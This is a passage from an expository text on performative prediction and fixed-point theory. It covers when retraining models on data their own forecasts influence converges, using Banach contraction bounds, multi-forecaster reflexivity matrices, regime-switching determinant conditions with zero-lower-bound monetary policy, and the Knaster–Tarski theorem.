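Applying the response repeatedly also helps in some borderline continuous cases. The responses 1 − p and e⁻ᵖ both have L = 1 for p between 0 and 1. Applying 1 − p twice returns the original forecast, so revision goes back and forth. Conrad shows that applying e⁻ᵖ twice gives a contraction with constant at most 1/e, or about 0.37, so revision converges to the consistent forecast, which is about 0.567. The results differ because 1 − p has slope −1 everywhere, while e⁻ᵖ is that steep only at p = 0.

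### Retraining as a contraction

When a developer retrains a model on the data that the previous model brought about, the fixed points of retraining are the performatively stable models. Three numbers determine whether Banach's theorem applies.

- The sensitivity ε is the Lipschitz constant of the distribution map D. Moving the parameters a distance s changes the data by at most εs in earth mover's distance.
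- The smoothness β limits the effect of data on the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to the parameters. Moving a data point a distance s changes the gradient at that point by at most βs.
- The strong convexity γ is a minimum curvature of the loss. With one parameter, it means that the slope of the loss rises by at least γ for each unit by which the parameter increases.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved in 2020 that retraining has a Lipschitz constant of at most εβ/γ. Let θ and φ be two deployed models, and let G(θ) and G(φ) be the models that result from retraining on D(θ) and D(φ). The argument is simplest when G(θ) and G(φ) lie in the interior of the parameter set, because the gradient of the average loss is then zero at each of them.

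1. Evaluate G(φ) on the wrong data, namely D(θ). The average gradient on D(θ) is zero at G(θ), and by strong convexity it grows by at least γ per unit of distance from there. At G(φ) its size is therefore at least γ ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖.
2. The average gradient at G(φ) is zero on D(φ). Turning D(φ) into D(θ) takes at most ε ‖θ − φ‖ of work, and each unit of work changes the average gradient by at most β. At G(φ), the average gradient on D(θ) therefore has size at most εβ ‖θ − φ‖.
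3. The first two steps limit the same gradient from below and above, so γ ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ εβ ‖θ − φ‖. Dividing by γ gives

‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − φ‖.

If ε is below γ/β, retraining is a contraction, so there is exactly one stable model. Each round multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ. The original proof by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues also covers models on the edge of the parameter set. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that the theorem does not require the family of models to contain a perfect predictor.

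The newspaper's single forecast is again a special case. With squared error, β and γ are both 2. Moving the forecast from p to p′ changes the chance of a run by |R(p) − R(p′)|. This is also the earth mover's distance between the two outcome distributions, so ε = L and the condition εβ/γ < 1 becomes L < 1.

In the biased-coin example, where the model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θX, let μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25. Retraining replaces θ with 0.2 + 0.25θ, so starting from 0 gives 0.2, 0.25, 0.2625, 0.2656 and so on. The stable value is 0.2/0.75, or about 0.267. Here too β and γ are both 2, so the theorem gives a constant of 0.25, exactly the factor by which the error shrinks each round.

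When X is 1, the stable model predicts heads with probability 0.767, which matches how often the coin lands heads. The performatively optimal model, θ = 0.4, predicts 0.9, but the coin then lands heads with probability 0.8. Its average squared error is still lower, at 0.170 against 0.179, because the higher prediction makes the coin less random. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together when feedback is weak. If moving a data point a distance s changes the loss by at most Ks, every stable model lies within 2Kε/γ of every optimal one.

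### Why convexity alone is not enough

A convex loss ensures that every local minimum on a fixed set of data is a global minimum, but it may not ensure that retraining converges when predictions affect the data. In a counterexample by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, the model is a number θ from −1 to 1, deploying θ makes the outcome y = εθ, and the loss is βyθ. If the deployed θ is positive, the outcome is too, and the loss is lowest at −1; if the deployed θ is negative, the loss is lowest at 1. Retraining from any value except 0 therefore ends up alternating between −1 and 1, however small ε is.

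The data respond weakly and continuously here, but the retrained model can jump. The loss is linear in θ, so γ is zero, and a tiny change in the data can reverse the slope and move the best model to the opposite end of the range. Adding a penalty of (λ/2)θ² prevents this by giving the loss curvature. Retraining then replaces θ with −(εβ/λ)θ as long as this stays between −1 and 1, and it converges to 0 whenever λ exceeds εβ. The penalty doesn't move the stable model in this example, but in general it does.

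Instead of refitting completely, a developer can take one small step down the gradient before each deployment. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain why this converges under the same limit, ε < γ/β, if the steps are small enough. The gradient on the current data differs from the gradient on the stable model's data, but below the limit the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, so each step still moves towards the stable model. Even one randomly drawn data point per step is enough if the step size shrinks over time. Deploying after every such step works well when feedback is weak, but collecting more data between deployments speeds up convergence when feedback is stronger.

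Complete retraining on samples is more demanding. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues show that it gets within any chosen distance δ of the stable model with high probability, but their proof halves the permitted sensitivity, to γ/(2β). The sample size in their theorem grows roughly as (1/(εδ))ᵐ, where m is the number of dimensions of a data point. A common credit dataset has 11 features and an outcome, so m is 12 and halving δ multiplies the sample size by about 4,000.

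### Distance between predictions

Whether a map is a contraction depends on the measure of distance. Conrad cites a theorem that if a map and all its repetitions each have exactly one fixed point, then some measure of distance makes the set complete and the map a contraction. This applies even to doubling a number, although doubling moves every number except 0 further from 0 under the usual measure. Such a measure would be useless to a forecaster, who wants small distances to mean small errors, but there is often more than one sensible measure to choose from.

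Parameters are a poor basis for comparing neural networks, because two networks with very different parameters can make identical predictions. The loss is also generally not convex in the parameters, so γ does not exist, but it is usually convex in the predictions. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, therefore assume that the data depend on a model only through its predictions. They measure the distance between two models as the root-mean-square difference between the models' predictions.

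They also replace the earth mover's distance with the χ² divergence, which averages the squared relative difference between two probability densities. Their sensitivity ε is the largest ratio of this divergence to the squared distance between the models. If γ is now the strong convexity of the loss in the predictions and M is the steepest slope of the loss, retraining has Lipschitz constant at most

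√(Cε) M/γ.

The constant C accounts for the possibility that two models differ more on the original population than on the data that a deployed model produces. If the expression is below 1 and the set of available prediction functions is convex, retraining converges to a unique set of predictions.

Using the χ² divergence puts a stricter limit on how the data can change. The divergence is infinite if a model brings about cases that were impossible under another model, such as applicants with a combination of features that no one had before. Mofakhami and colleagues show with an example why the earth mover's distance would not be enough. A model with parameter s between 1 and 3 predicts (s/ε)x for a person with feature x. Once it is deployed, everyone's feature becomes εs, so different models produce nearly the same data when ε is small. The loss is lowest when the prediction is 3.75. Retraining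 therefore picks a new s′ for which s′ × s = 3.75, and if it starts at 1.5, it alternates between 1.5 and 2.5 forever. The features change only slightly, but the predictions change a great deal because the slope s/ε is so large.

The guarantee is weaker for actual neural networks, because the functions that a network of fixed size can represent generally do not form a convex set. The average of two networks' predictions may require a larger network. For squared error, Mofakhami and colleagues prove convergence to a neighbourhood of the stable predictor. This neighbourhood shrinks as the network's ability to approximate the best predictor improves. Their result also requires a Lipschitz condition that is twice as strict.

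They add that people often react to decisions instead of predictions, and leave that case open. This gap is serious because a bank that rejects everyone above a certain predicted risk can reverse many decisions with a small change in its predictions.

### How far the limits can be relaxed

*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) shows that the convergence rate εβ/γ cannot be improved in general without further assumptions or a different procedure. It gives an example that meets all the assumptions and in which the error after t rounds of retraining shrinks no faster than (εβ/γ)ᵗ. Retraining can still converge faster in particular cases, because ε, β and γ each describe the worst case.

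Khorsandi and colleagues improve the limit based on predictions by measuring the difference between two models' predictions on the data that one of the models brings about, instead of on the original population. This removes C from the constant, which becomes √ε M/γ under the new definition of ε. The new constant is never larger than the old one, because the new ε is at most C times the old one. They prove that this rate is also tight, and that retraining can fail to converge when the constant exceeds 1.

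Training each new model on older data as well as the latest can make forecasts converge when ordinary revision does not. Under the response R(p) = 1 − p, for example, ordinary revision alternates between 0.3 and 0.7. If the editor prints 0.3, then 0.7, and after that always prints the average of the last two outcomes, the next forecasts are 0.5, 0.4, 0.55, 0.525 and 0.4625, and they converge to 0.5. Averaging dampens the alternation and leaves the consistent forecast at 0.5.

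For models, Khorsandi and colleagues prove that averaging the last two sets of data gives convergence for constants up to 2/√3 (about 1.155), provided C is close to 1. The gain is modest. Under the original assumptions of Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, no weighting of past data can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than (εβ/(2γ))ᵗ. Beyond the limits on the constant, finding a stable model by any method can be computationally hard.

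### Several forecasters

Forecasters can also influence one another's outcomes. Suppose one analyst forecasts the price of wheat and another the price of barley. A higher barley forecast leads farmers to plant barley in place of wheat, which makes wheat scarcer and dearer, and the reverse holds for wheat forecasts. After forecasts of w dollars for wheat and b dollars for barley, let the prices be

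wheat: 2 + 2b, and barley: 2 + 0.2w.

The only consistent pair of forecasts is 10 for wheat and 4 for barley. If both analysts start at 0 and print the latest price each time, the wheat forecasts are 2, 6, 6.8, 8.4 and 8.72, and the barley forecasts are 2, 2.4, 3.2, 3.36 and 3.68. Both converge, even though a one-dollar error in the barley forecast causes a two-dollar error in the next wheat forecast. That two-dollar error causes an error of only 0.4 dollars in the next barley forecast. Two rounds multiply every error by 0.4, so the map applied twice is a contraction.

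Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, generalize this to any number of forecasters who retrain at the same time on data that all their models influence. Let μᵢ be the strong convexity of forecaster i's average loss. Let aᵢⱼ be the most by which a unit change in forecaster j's model can change the gradient of that loss. The argument that gave εβ/γ now shows that a unit change in model j moves forecaster i's retrained model by at most

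Γᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ/μᵢ.

These numbers form the reflexivity matrix Γ. With one forecaster, Γ is a single number, at most εβ/γ. In the grain example, with squared error, the entries of Γ are 2 for the effect of barley on wheat, 0.2 for the effect of wheat on barley, and 0 for each forecast's effect on its own price.

We can tell when retraining converges by comparing two runs that start from different models. The distances between the runs form a vector with one entry per forecaster. Each round of retraining gives a new vector that is at most Γ times the old one, entry by entry, so after t rounds the vector is at most Γᵗ times the original. Γᵗ shrinks to zero if and only if the spectral radius of Γ, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. The spectral radius is the long-run growth factor per round, and in the grain example it is √(2 × 0.2), or about 0.63.

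Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that if the spectral radius is below 1, retraining is a contraction under a suitable distance. There are then positive weights q₁, q₂, … and a number α below 1 such that Γ multiplied by the list of weights is at most α times that list. The suitable distance is the largest of the forecasters' individual distances after each is divided by that forecaster's weight. Each round of retraining multiplies this distance by at most α, so Banach's theorem gives exactly one stable set of models and convergence from any start. The weights act like units. In the grain example, if wheat errors are measured in units of about 3.16 dollars and barley errors in dollars, the larger of the two falls by at least 37% in every round.

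An earlier condition by Narang and colleagues combines all the feedback into one constant. For simple forecasts with squared error, the condition requires this constant, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of Γ, to be below 1. The grain example fails this test because one entry is 2. Mahrous and Di Pietro give a clearer example, in which k forecasters form a ring and each influences only the next one, with strength c. Every error shrinks by the factor c as it passes to the next forecaster, so retraining converges whenever c is below 1. The spectral radius is also c, but the constant is c√k. With 100 forecasters and c = 0.5, errors halve in every round, yet the constant is 5. The condition would guarantee convergence only for c below 0.1, because the constant adds up influences that never act on the same forecaster.

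The matrix condition can also be too strict, because Γ contains the size of each influence but not its direction. Suppose two forecasts x and y lead to outcomes 0.6x + 0.6y and 0.6y − 0.6x. Every entry of Γ is 0.6, and its spectral radius is 1.2. Revision still converges to zero, because the opposite signs partly cancel and errors shrink by a factor of about 0.85 per round. A spectral radius above 1 therefore does not prove instability. However, Mahrous and Di Pietro show that no general guarantee extends above 1. They construct noisy cases in which every learner's excess loss grows in proportion to time over a limited period.

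Even with a spectral radius below 1, errors can grow at first. For example, if the wheat forecast starts at its consistent value and the barley forecast starts one dollar too high, the largest error doubles in the first round before it shrinks.

Γ is difficult to estimate in practice. Each entry describes how one forecaster's best model would change if another forecaster deployed a different model. When both react to the same event, such as a drought, their models move together even if neither influences the other. An analyst who treats that correlation as influence would overestimate the feedback and could wrongly infer a risk of instability.

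## Strong and regime-switching responses

If the response function R is a contraction, exactly one consistent forecast exists, and repeated revision converges to it. Once the Lipschitz constant L reaches 1, Banach's theorem no longer applies, and some of these properties can hold without the others. Continuity still guarantees existence for forecasts within fixed bounds. Uniqueness and convergence depend on the direction of the response as well as its strength, and L measures only the strength.

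Straight-line responses are the simplest case. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) considers a video platform that displays a video more prominently when it predicts a long watch time. Suppose viewers watch for a + bp minutes on average when the platform predicts p minutes, where a reflects the quality of the video and b the effect of the prediction. A fixed point is a prediction that satisfies a + bp = p, and the only one is a/(1 − b), unless b is 1. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from this fixed point by b, so retraining converges only if b lies between −1 and 1.

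### Steep self-defeating responses

For a single number, uniqueness needs only that g(p) = R(p) − p, the amount by which the outcome exceeds the forecast, be strictly decreasing. A strictly decreasing function cannot be zero twice. In terms of R, the condition is that for any two forecasts p < q,

R(q) − R(p) < q − p.

When the forecast rises, the outcome may fall by any amount, but any rise in the outcome must be smaller than the rise in the forecast. A smooth response meets this condition if its slope is below 1 everywhere, even if the slope is far below zero. If R is also continuous and stays between 0 and 1, exactly one forecast is consistent.

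This covers every continuous response in which a higher forecast never raises the outcome. In the election with an underdog effect, for example, L was 2, but there was still only one correct forecast, about 50.67%.

For a bank-run example, suppose a central bank lends more as the published chance of a run rises, so that

R(p) = 1.1 − 1.5p,

cut off at 0 and 1. The cutoffs make a run certain for forecasts up to about 0.067 and impossible for forecasts from about 0.733. The only consistent forecast is 1.1/2.5 = 0.44. But an editor who starts at 0.4 and prints each outcome as the next forecast gets 0.5, 0.35, 0.575, 0.2375, 0.744, and then 0, 1, 0, 1 without end. Each revision lands on the other side of 0.44 with an error 1.5 times as large, until the cutoffs stop the growth. Every start except 0.44 itself ends in this cycle. Starting at 0.4401 only delays it, and the 21st revision is 0.

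### Moving part of the way

The editor can avoid the cycle by moving only a fraction w of the way from the old forecast to the outcome:

new forecast = p + w(R(p) − p).

Partial revision leaves the consistent forecasts unchanged, because the correction is zero exactly when R(p) = p. In the example, it multiplies the error by 1 − 2.5w on the sloping part of the response, and this factor is between −1 and 1 when w is between 0 and 0.8. With w = 0.5, the forecasts after 0.4 are 0.45, 0.4375 and 0.4406, and the error shrinks to a quarter of its size at each step. On the flat parts the slope of the revision is 1 − w, so for any w between 0 and 0.8 partial revision is a contraction on the whole range and converges to 0.44 from any start. With w = 0.9 the revision is still too large, and the forecasts end up alternating between 0.088 and 0.88.

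More generally, suppose the slope of R stays below some constant less than 1 and never falls below −s. Partial revision then converges for every w below 2/(1 + s), so to choose w the editor only needs a limit on how steeply the outcome can fall as the prediction rises.

Retraining by small gradient steps is a form of partial revision. With squared error, a step of size η gives w = 2η. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues' convergence theorem for such steps requires a sensitivity below 1/2 in this case, because it covers feedback in either direction. Here the sensitivity is 1.5, but the steps still converge because the feedback is self-defeating.

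For the response a + bp without cutoffs, the possibilities are:

| Slope b | Consistent forecasts | Full revision | Partial revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below −1 | One | Swings ever more widely | Converges if w < 2/(1 − b) |
| −1 | One | Alternates | Converges if w < 1 |
| Between −1 and 1 | One | Converges | Converges |
| 1 | None, or all | Drifts, or stays put | Drifts, or stays put |
| Above 1 | One | Runs away | Runs away |

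Curved responses can produce more complicated behaviour than cycles. Suppose people like a restaurant to be busy but not packed, and a forecast that a share p of its seats will be full leads to a share 4p(1 − p). The forecasts 0 and 0.75 are consistent, but the response has slopes 4 and −2 there, so full revision moves nearby forecasts away from both. Two editors who start at 0.3 and 0.301 are at 0.45 and 0.72 after eight revisions. If they instead move a third of the way towards the resulting share each time, both converge to 0.75.

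Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, find a similar dependence on step size when several forecasters predict the same outcome. They prove that the forecasts converge under suitable conditions but can become unstable and chaotic when the forecasters update in steps that are too large. Mahrous and Di Pietro identify this as Li–Yorke chaos, in which many pairs of starting points lead to sequences that repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then separate.

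### Slopes above 1

Partial revision does not help when b is above 1, because each revision multiplies the error by 1 + w(b − 1), which is then above 1. Suppose a video's watch time is 2 + 1.5p minutes when the predicted watch time is p minutes. The formula a/(1 − b) gives a fixed point of −4 minutes, which is impossible. Retraining from a prediction of 0 gives 2, 5, 9.5 and so on.

Hardt's remedy is to add a penalty of δ times the squared prediction to the squared error. Retraining then replaces p with (a + bp)/(1 + δ), and the predictions converge to a/(1 + δ − b) whenever |b| < 1 + δ. With δ = 3, the limit for this video is 0.8 minutes.

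The limit is not a consistent forecast, because the outcome is 1 + δ times the prediction. With δ = 3, a prediction of 0.8 leads to a watch time of 3.2 minutes. The penalty does preserve the ranking of videos if b is the same for all of them. Their predictions then settle in proportion to their quality a, even when feedback is much stronger than quality. Hardt also analyses feedback that varies between videos, where the proportionality fails and a worse video can rank higher. With δ = 3, a video with a = 2 and b = 0.5 settles at 0.57, while one with a = 1.5 and b = 2.5 settles at 1.

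If the response is a straight line, there is also a way to find the consistent forecast without waiting for convergence. Hardt proves that two updates are enough. In the central bank example, the forecasts 0.4, 0.5 and 0.35 give

b = (0.35 − 0.5)/(0.5 − 0.4) = −1.5 and a = 0.5 + 1.5 × 0.4 = 1.1,

and so 1.1/2.5 = 0.44, although the revisions themselves were moving away from it. The shortcut relies on the response being straight and unchanging. An editor who applied it to the later forecasts 0, 1 and 0 would infer a slope of −1 and print 0.5, after which the chance of a run is 0.35.

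### A Lipschitz constant of exactly 1

When L = 1, a response can preserve all distances between forecasts, as R(p) = p and R(p) = 1 − p do. It can also exceed every forecast below 1. For example, if R(p) = min(p + 0.1, 1), the only consistent forecast is 1.

When a forecast consists of two numbers, the response can also rotate it. In Palacio-Vera's model, hermits avoid trackers and trackers follow hermits. If the forecast is that a share x of the hermits and a share y of the trackers will go to a certain bar, then a share 1 − y of the hermits and a share x of the trackers go. The only consistent forecast is 0.5 for both groups. Starting from (0.9, 0.5), full revision gives (0.5, 0.9), (0.1, 0.5), (0.5, 0.1) and then (0.9, 0.5) again. Each revision moves the forecast a quarter turn around the consistent forecast without changing its distance from it.

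Moving halfway cuts across the circle and multiplies the distance by 1/√2, or about 0.71. More generally, if L is at most 1 under ordinary distance and a consistent forecast exists, repeatedly moving any fixed fraction of the way, between 0 and 1, converges to a consistent forecast.

Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, recommend another kind of averaging, Halpern iteration, which also works for other measures of distance. Each new forecast is a weighted average of the first forecast and the latest outcome, and the weight on the first forecast falls over time, for example as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4. For R(p) = 1 − p and a start of 0.3, the next forecasts are 0.5, 0.433, 0.5, 0.46, 0.5 and 0.471. The number of rounds needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the acceptable error.

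That is slow compared with a strong contraction but can be much faster than a weak one. If L is 0.999, full revision may need about 6,900 rounds to reduce the error a thousandfold. Farina and Perdomo also avoid this slowdown in retraining. They find a random mixture of models that meets a slightly stricter version of stability, then average its parameters. They prove that this average is itself a stable model, to within the chosen error, if the constant from the retraining theorem, εβ/γ, is at most 1. The number of deployments does not depend on how close the constant is to 1. If the constant is above 1, the average may not be stable.

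For forecasts of several numbers, the condition that replaces a slope below 1 is

(R(p) − R(q)) · (p − q) < |p − q|²

for any two different forecasts p and q, where the dot multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. Two consistent forecasts would make the sides equal, so there can be at most one. Rotation by a quarter turn makes the left side zero, and this remains true if the response also triples every distance. Full revision then triples the error each round, but partial revision converges if w is below 0.2. The stronger the rotation, the smaller the steps must be.

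### The bank-run curve

The bank-run curve of Oesterheld and colleagues,

R(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

is increasing for practical purposes, so full revision does not overshoot. Here the failure of the contraction condition costs uniqueness instead. The slope is above 1 for forecasts between 0.3 and about 0.77, so g rises there, and this leaves room for three consistent forecasts.

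Near a consistent forecast, each revision multiplies a small error by approximately the slope at that point. Revision can therefore settle at 0.1 or 0.9, where the slopes are 0.4 and 0.64, but moves away from 0.6, where the slope is 1.225. Starting from 0.2, revision gives 0.158, 0.129 and 0.113, and the last step cuts the error by more than half. Starting from 0.61, revision gives 0.6122, which is further from 0.6.

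Oesterheld and colleagues state the corresponding rule for forecasts of several numbers. If R is continuously differentiable at a consistent forecast and its Jacobian there has a spectral radius below 1, revision converges to that forecast from any start close enough to it. The rule doesn't restrict R elsewhere, so several consistent forecasts can satisfy it at once.

If R is smooth and is never tangent to the diagonal where they meet, its slope alternates between below 1 and above 1 from one consistent forecast to the next. The function g(p) = R(p) − p is at least zero at p = 0 and at most zero at p = 1. Between any two points where g crosses zero going down, it must cross going up, and there the slope of R is above 1. So if the slope is below 1 at every consistent forecast, there is only one consistent forecast, even if R is steep elsewhere. To use this test, however, a forecaster must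 already know where the consistent forecasts could be.

The number of consistent forecasts can also change when outside events shift the curve. For forecasts between 0.6 and 0.9, the outcome exceeds the forecast by at most 0.022. If good news about the bank lowers the chance of a run by 0.03 at every forecast, the two higher consistent forecasts disappear and only one remains, at about 0.056. To guarantee a single consistent forecast despite such news, a forecaster has to check that there is exactly one solution however far the curve is shifted up or down.

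### Two slopes and a kink

That question has a simple answer when R consists of two straight lines that meet at a kink. Let the kink be at k, let c be the outcome there, and let the slopes be a₁ below k and a₂ above it. On either side, R(p) = p becomes

(1 − a)(p − k) = c − k,

with a equal to a₁ or a₂. A solution counts only if it lies on the side where its slope applies.

If 1 − a₁ and 1 − a₂ are both positive, only the upper line has a solution on its own side when c is above k, and only the lower line does when c is below k. If both are negative, the roles swap, and there is still exactly one solution. If the signs differ, both lines have solutions on their own sides when c is on one side of k, and neither does when c is on the other, so there are either two solutions or none. If one slope is exactly 1, there may be no solution or infinitely many. Therefore, when p can be any number,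 there is exactly one solution for every intercept if and only if 1 − a₁ and 1 − a₂ have the same sign.

For example, suppose the chance of a bank run rises with the forecast, with slope 0.2 for forecasts below 0.5 and slope 1.5 above. Then 1 − a is 0.8 below 0.5 and −0.5 above. If a forecast of 0.5 produces a 0.45 chance of a run, forecasts of 0.4375 and 0.6 are consistent. If it produces a 0.55 chance, neither line has a consistent forecast. However, a probability cannot exceed 1, and this cap adds a third, flat regime in which a forecast of 1 is consistent in both cases. The existence proof for continuous responses therefore still holds, but in the second case the only consistent forecast is that a run is certain. Prices and interest rates may have no such cap, so similar responses could leave them with no consistent forecast.

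The sign condition does not ensure convergence. If both slopes are 1.5, each intercept gives exactly one solution, but revising the prediction moves it away from that solution.

### The determinant condition

*Coherency Conditions in Simultaneous Linear Equation Models with Endogenous Switching Regimes* (Gourieroux, Laffont and Monfort, 1980) gives a condition for a system of linear equations in many variables to have exactly one solution when the coefficients depend on the solution itself. Its applications include markets that do not clear and people who select themselves into groups.

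In the notation of forecasts, let R be continuous and let it follow a different matrix of slopes Aᵢ in each regime, where the signs of linear expressions in the forecast determine the regime. Exactly one forecast is consistent for every choice of intercepts if and only if the determinants

det(I − Aᵢ)

all have the same sign, where I is the identity matrix. With one variable the determinant is simply 1 − aᵢ.

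The determinant includes feedback that passes through other variables. Suppose two banks lend to each other, and a newspaper publishes chances x and y of a run at each. The chance at the second bank is 0.5 + 0.5(x − 0.5). At the first it is

c + a(x − 0.5) + 0.5(y − 0.5),

where a is 0.2 for x below 0.5 and 0.8 above. Both values of a are below 1, so each bank looks safe from multiple solutions when considered alone. But a higher x also raises y, which raises x again, and the determinant is 1 − a − 0.25. It equals 0.55 in the lower regime and −0.05 in the upper one. If we ignore the caps at 0 and 1, c = 0.49 gives two solutions, with x at about 0.48 and at 0.7, and c = 0.51 gives none.

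### Interest rates at zero

Central banks face a kink because they have little room to cut interest rates below zero. Ascari and Mavroeidis (2020), in *The unbearable lightness of equilibria in a low interest rate environment*, apply the determinant condition to economic models with rational expectations. In these models, people's forecasts must be correct on average, given how the economy responds to them. A solution is a consistent forecast that everyone believes. Ascari and Mavroeidis call a model incoherent if it has no solution and incomplete if it has several.

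One of their examples has a single variable. Let p be the forecast interest rate, measured as a deviation from its normal level μ, so that the rate is zero when p = −μ. Expected inflation rises one for one with p, and it also rises when households become keener to save. The central bank responds to each point of expected inflation by moving the rate ψ points. This gives

R(p) = max(−μ, ψp + s),

where s combines the effect of households' wish to save with any unplanned change in policy. The slopes are 0 and ψ, so there is exactly one solution for every s only if ψ is below 1. Yet standard monetary policy follows the Taylor principle, which requires ψ above 1 so that the central bank more than offsets a rise in inflation.

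With ψ = 1.5 and a normal rate of 2%, the limit on s is (ψ − 1)μ = 1 percentage point. If s is 0.5, interest rates of 1% and 0% are both consistent. If s is 1.2, neither line has a valid solution. A forecast of 0% leads the bank to set 0.2%, a forecast of 0.2% leads it to set 0.5%, and the rate rises without limit.

The same problem appears if the central bank responds to current inflation instead of expected inflation. Suppose the shock to households' wish to save switches between two values, which persist with probabilities 0.8 and 0.9. The rate can be zero or positive in each state, so there are four regimes. With ψ = 1.5, the determinant is 0.4 when the rate is positive in both states, 0.7 when it is zero in both, and −0.5 or −0.65 when it is zero in only one. The signs differ, so some shocks leave the model without a solution. Ascari and Mavroeidis prove that this also happens in the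 basic New Keynesian model, which has equations for spending, price setting and the interest rate, whenever ψ is above 1. For calibrations from earlier studies, they find an upper limit on ψ between 0.494 and 1.

Economists can restore existence by assuming that shocks are never too large. Suppose the central bank responds to current inflation with ψ = 1.5, the normal rate is 2%, and a slump continues each period with probability 0.8 and does not return once it ends. A solution then exists only if the shock lowers the real interest rate by no more than about 1.2 points. This limit applies to the worst possible shock, so a small variance is not enough. It also conflicts with the usual assumption that different shocks are independent, because an unplanned rate rise that is harmless in normal times can remove the solution when households are keen to save. Even when the limits guarantee a solution,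 there may be up to 2ᵏ of them if the shocks have k possible states.

Ascari and Mavroeidis prefer to change the model of policy. If a central bank buys bonds when its rate is at zero, it can keep stimulating spending, which makes the kink less sharp. If the purchases fully replace rate cuts, the kink in spending disappears and so does the need to rule out large shocks.

The kink at a zero interest rate removes solutions only when expectations must agree with the outcomes they help to cause. *Coherence without Rationality at the Zero Lower Bound* (2022) applies the 1980 theorem to a similar economy but takes people's expectations as given. The determinants are then 1 when the rate is zero and 1 + λσψ when it is positive, where λ measures how strongly prices respond to output and σ how strongly spending responds to interest rates. Both determinants are positive, so current output and inflation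 always have exactly one solution, whatever people expect.

### Regimes that meet at a jump

The determinant condition assumes that R is continuous. If R jumps, slopes are not enough to determine whether a fixed point exists and is unique, because that depends on where the jump lies relative to the diagonal.

Suppose both slopes are below 1 and the regimes meet at a cutoff k. If the outcomes just below k and at k are both above k or both below it, there is exactly one solution when p can be any number. If the outcome jumps upward across the diagonal, there are two solutions, one in each regime. If it jumps downward across the diagonal, there are none. With a downward jump, g is still strictly decreasing, so the uniqueness condition holds, but g can jump past zero without equaling it.

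For example, an outcome might rise with the forecast at a slope of 0.2 on both sides of a cutoff at 0.5, but drop from 0.6 to 0.4 at the cutoff. No forecast is correct, even though the response is weak within each regime. Full revision eventually alternates between about 0.583 and 0.417. Smaller steps bring the forecasts closer to 0.5 but do not make them accurate, because the outcome is about 0.6 when the forecast is slightly below the cutoff and about 0.4 when it is at or slightly above it. Each forecast is then wrong by about 0.1, although the average outcome over many rounds matches the average forecast.

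## Threshold responses and the Knaster–Tarski theorem

A response that jumps downward may have no consistent forecast. Upward jumps do not cause this problem, because a graph that starts above the diagonal cannot get below it by jumping up. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees a consistent forecast even when the response function R is discontinuous, provided that R is increasing, meaning that a higher forecast never leads to a lower outcome.

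The economists Milgrom and Roberts noted in 1990 that in some models of bank runs, each depositor has more reason to withdraw as more of the others do. If depositors believe the newspaper, a higher published chance of a run therefore gives each of them more reason to withdraw.

### The theorem and its proof

An upper bound of a set of forecasts is a forecast at least as high as all of them. A complete lattice is an ordered set in which every subset has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. The numbers from 0 to 1 form a complete lattice, and so do the whole percentages from 0 to 100.

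Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski proved a version of the theorem for families of sets in 1927. Tarski found the general form in 1939 and published it in *A Lattice-Theoretical Fixpoint Theorem and Its Applications* (1955). An increasing map R from a complete lattice to itself has a least and a greatest fixed point, and its fixed points form a complete lattice.

To find the greatest fixed point, let S be the set of forecasts p with p ≤ R(p), meaning that the outcome is at least as high as the forecast. S contains the lowest forecast. Let u be the least upper bound of S.

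1. u ≤ R(u). Every p in S is at most u, so R(p) ≤ R(u) because R is increasing. Since p ≤ R(p), it follows that p ≤ R(u). R(u) is therefore an upper bound of S, and u is the least one.
2. R(u) ≤ u. Applying R to both sides of u ≤ R(u) gives R(u) ≤ R(R(u)). R(u) therefore belongs to S, so it is at most u.
3. Hence R(u) = u. Every fixed point belongs to S, so no fixed point is higher than u.

The same argument with the order reversed shows that the least fixed point is the greatest lower bound of the forecasts with R(p) ≤ p. Both arguments use the order of the forecasts and the existence of the bounds, but not continuity or a measure of distance.

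### The upward step

In the running example, the chance of a bank run is 0.1 after a forecast below 0.5 and 0.8 after a forecast of 0.5 or more. This chance is at least as high as the forecast p when p is between 0 and 0.1 or between 0.5 and 0.8. The least upper bound of these forecasts, 0.8, is the greatest consistent forecast. The chance is at most as high as the forecast when p is at least 0.1 but below 0.5, or between 0.8 and 1. The greatest lower bound of these forecasts, 0.1, is the least consistent forecast. No other forecast is consistent, because the chance of a run is always either 0.1 or 0.8.

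Now suppose the outcome is a when the forecast is below a cutoff c and b when it is at least c, where a < b. The forecast a is consistent if a < c, and the forecast b is consistent if c ≤ b. At least one of them is consistent wherever the cutoff is, because if a < c fails, then c ≤ a < b, so b is consistent. Both are consistent when a < c ≤ b.

The theorem also applies to forecasts restricted to a grid, such as whole numbers. So if a higher election forecast never lowers the vote, at least one whole-number forecast is exactly right.

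### Davis's converse

Without completeness, an increasing function may have no fixed point. Suppose that R(p) = 0.25 + p/2, whose only consistent forecast is 0.5, and that the newspaper refuses to print 0.5. The forecasts below 0.5 then have no least upper bound among the printable ones. R is still increasing and still maps printable forecasts to printable forecasts, but it has no fixed point among them.

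A lattice is an ordered set in which any two elements have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. Tarski asked whether every incomplete lattice has an increasing map to itself with no fixed point. Davis (1955) proved in *A Characterization of Complete Lattices* that every one does. Therefore, if every increasing map from a lattice to itself has a fixed point, the lattice is complete.

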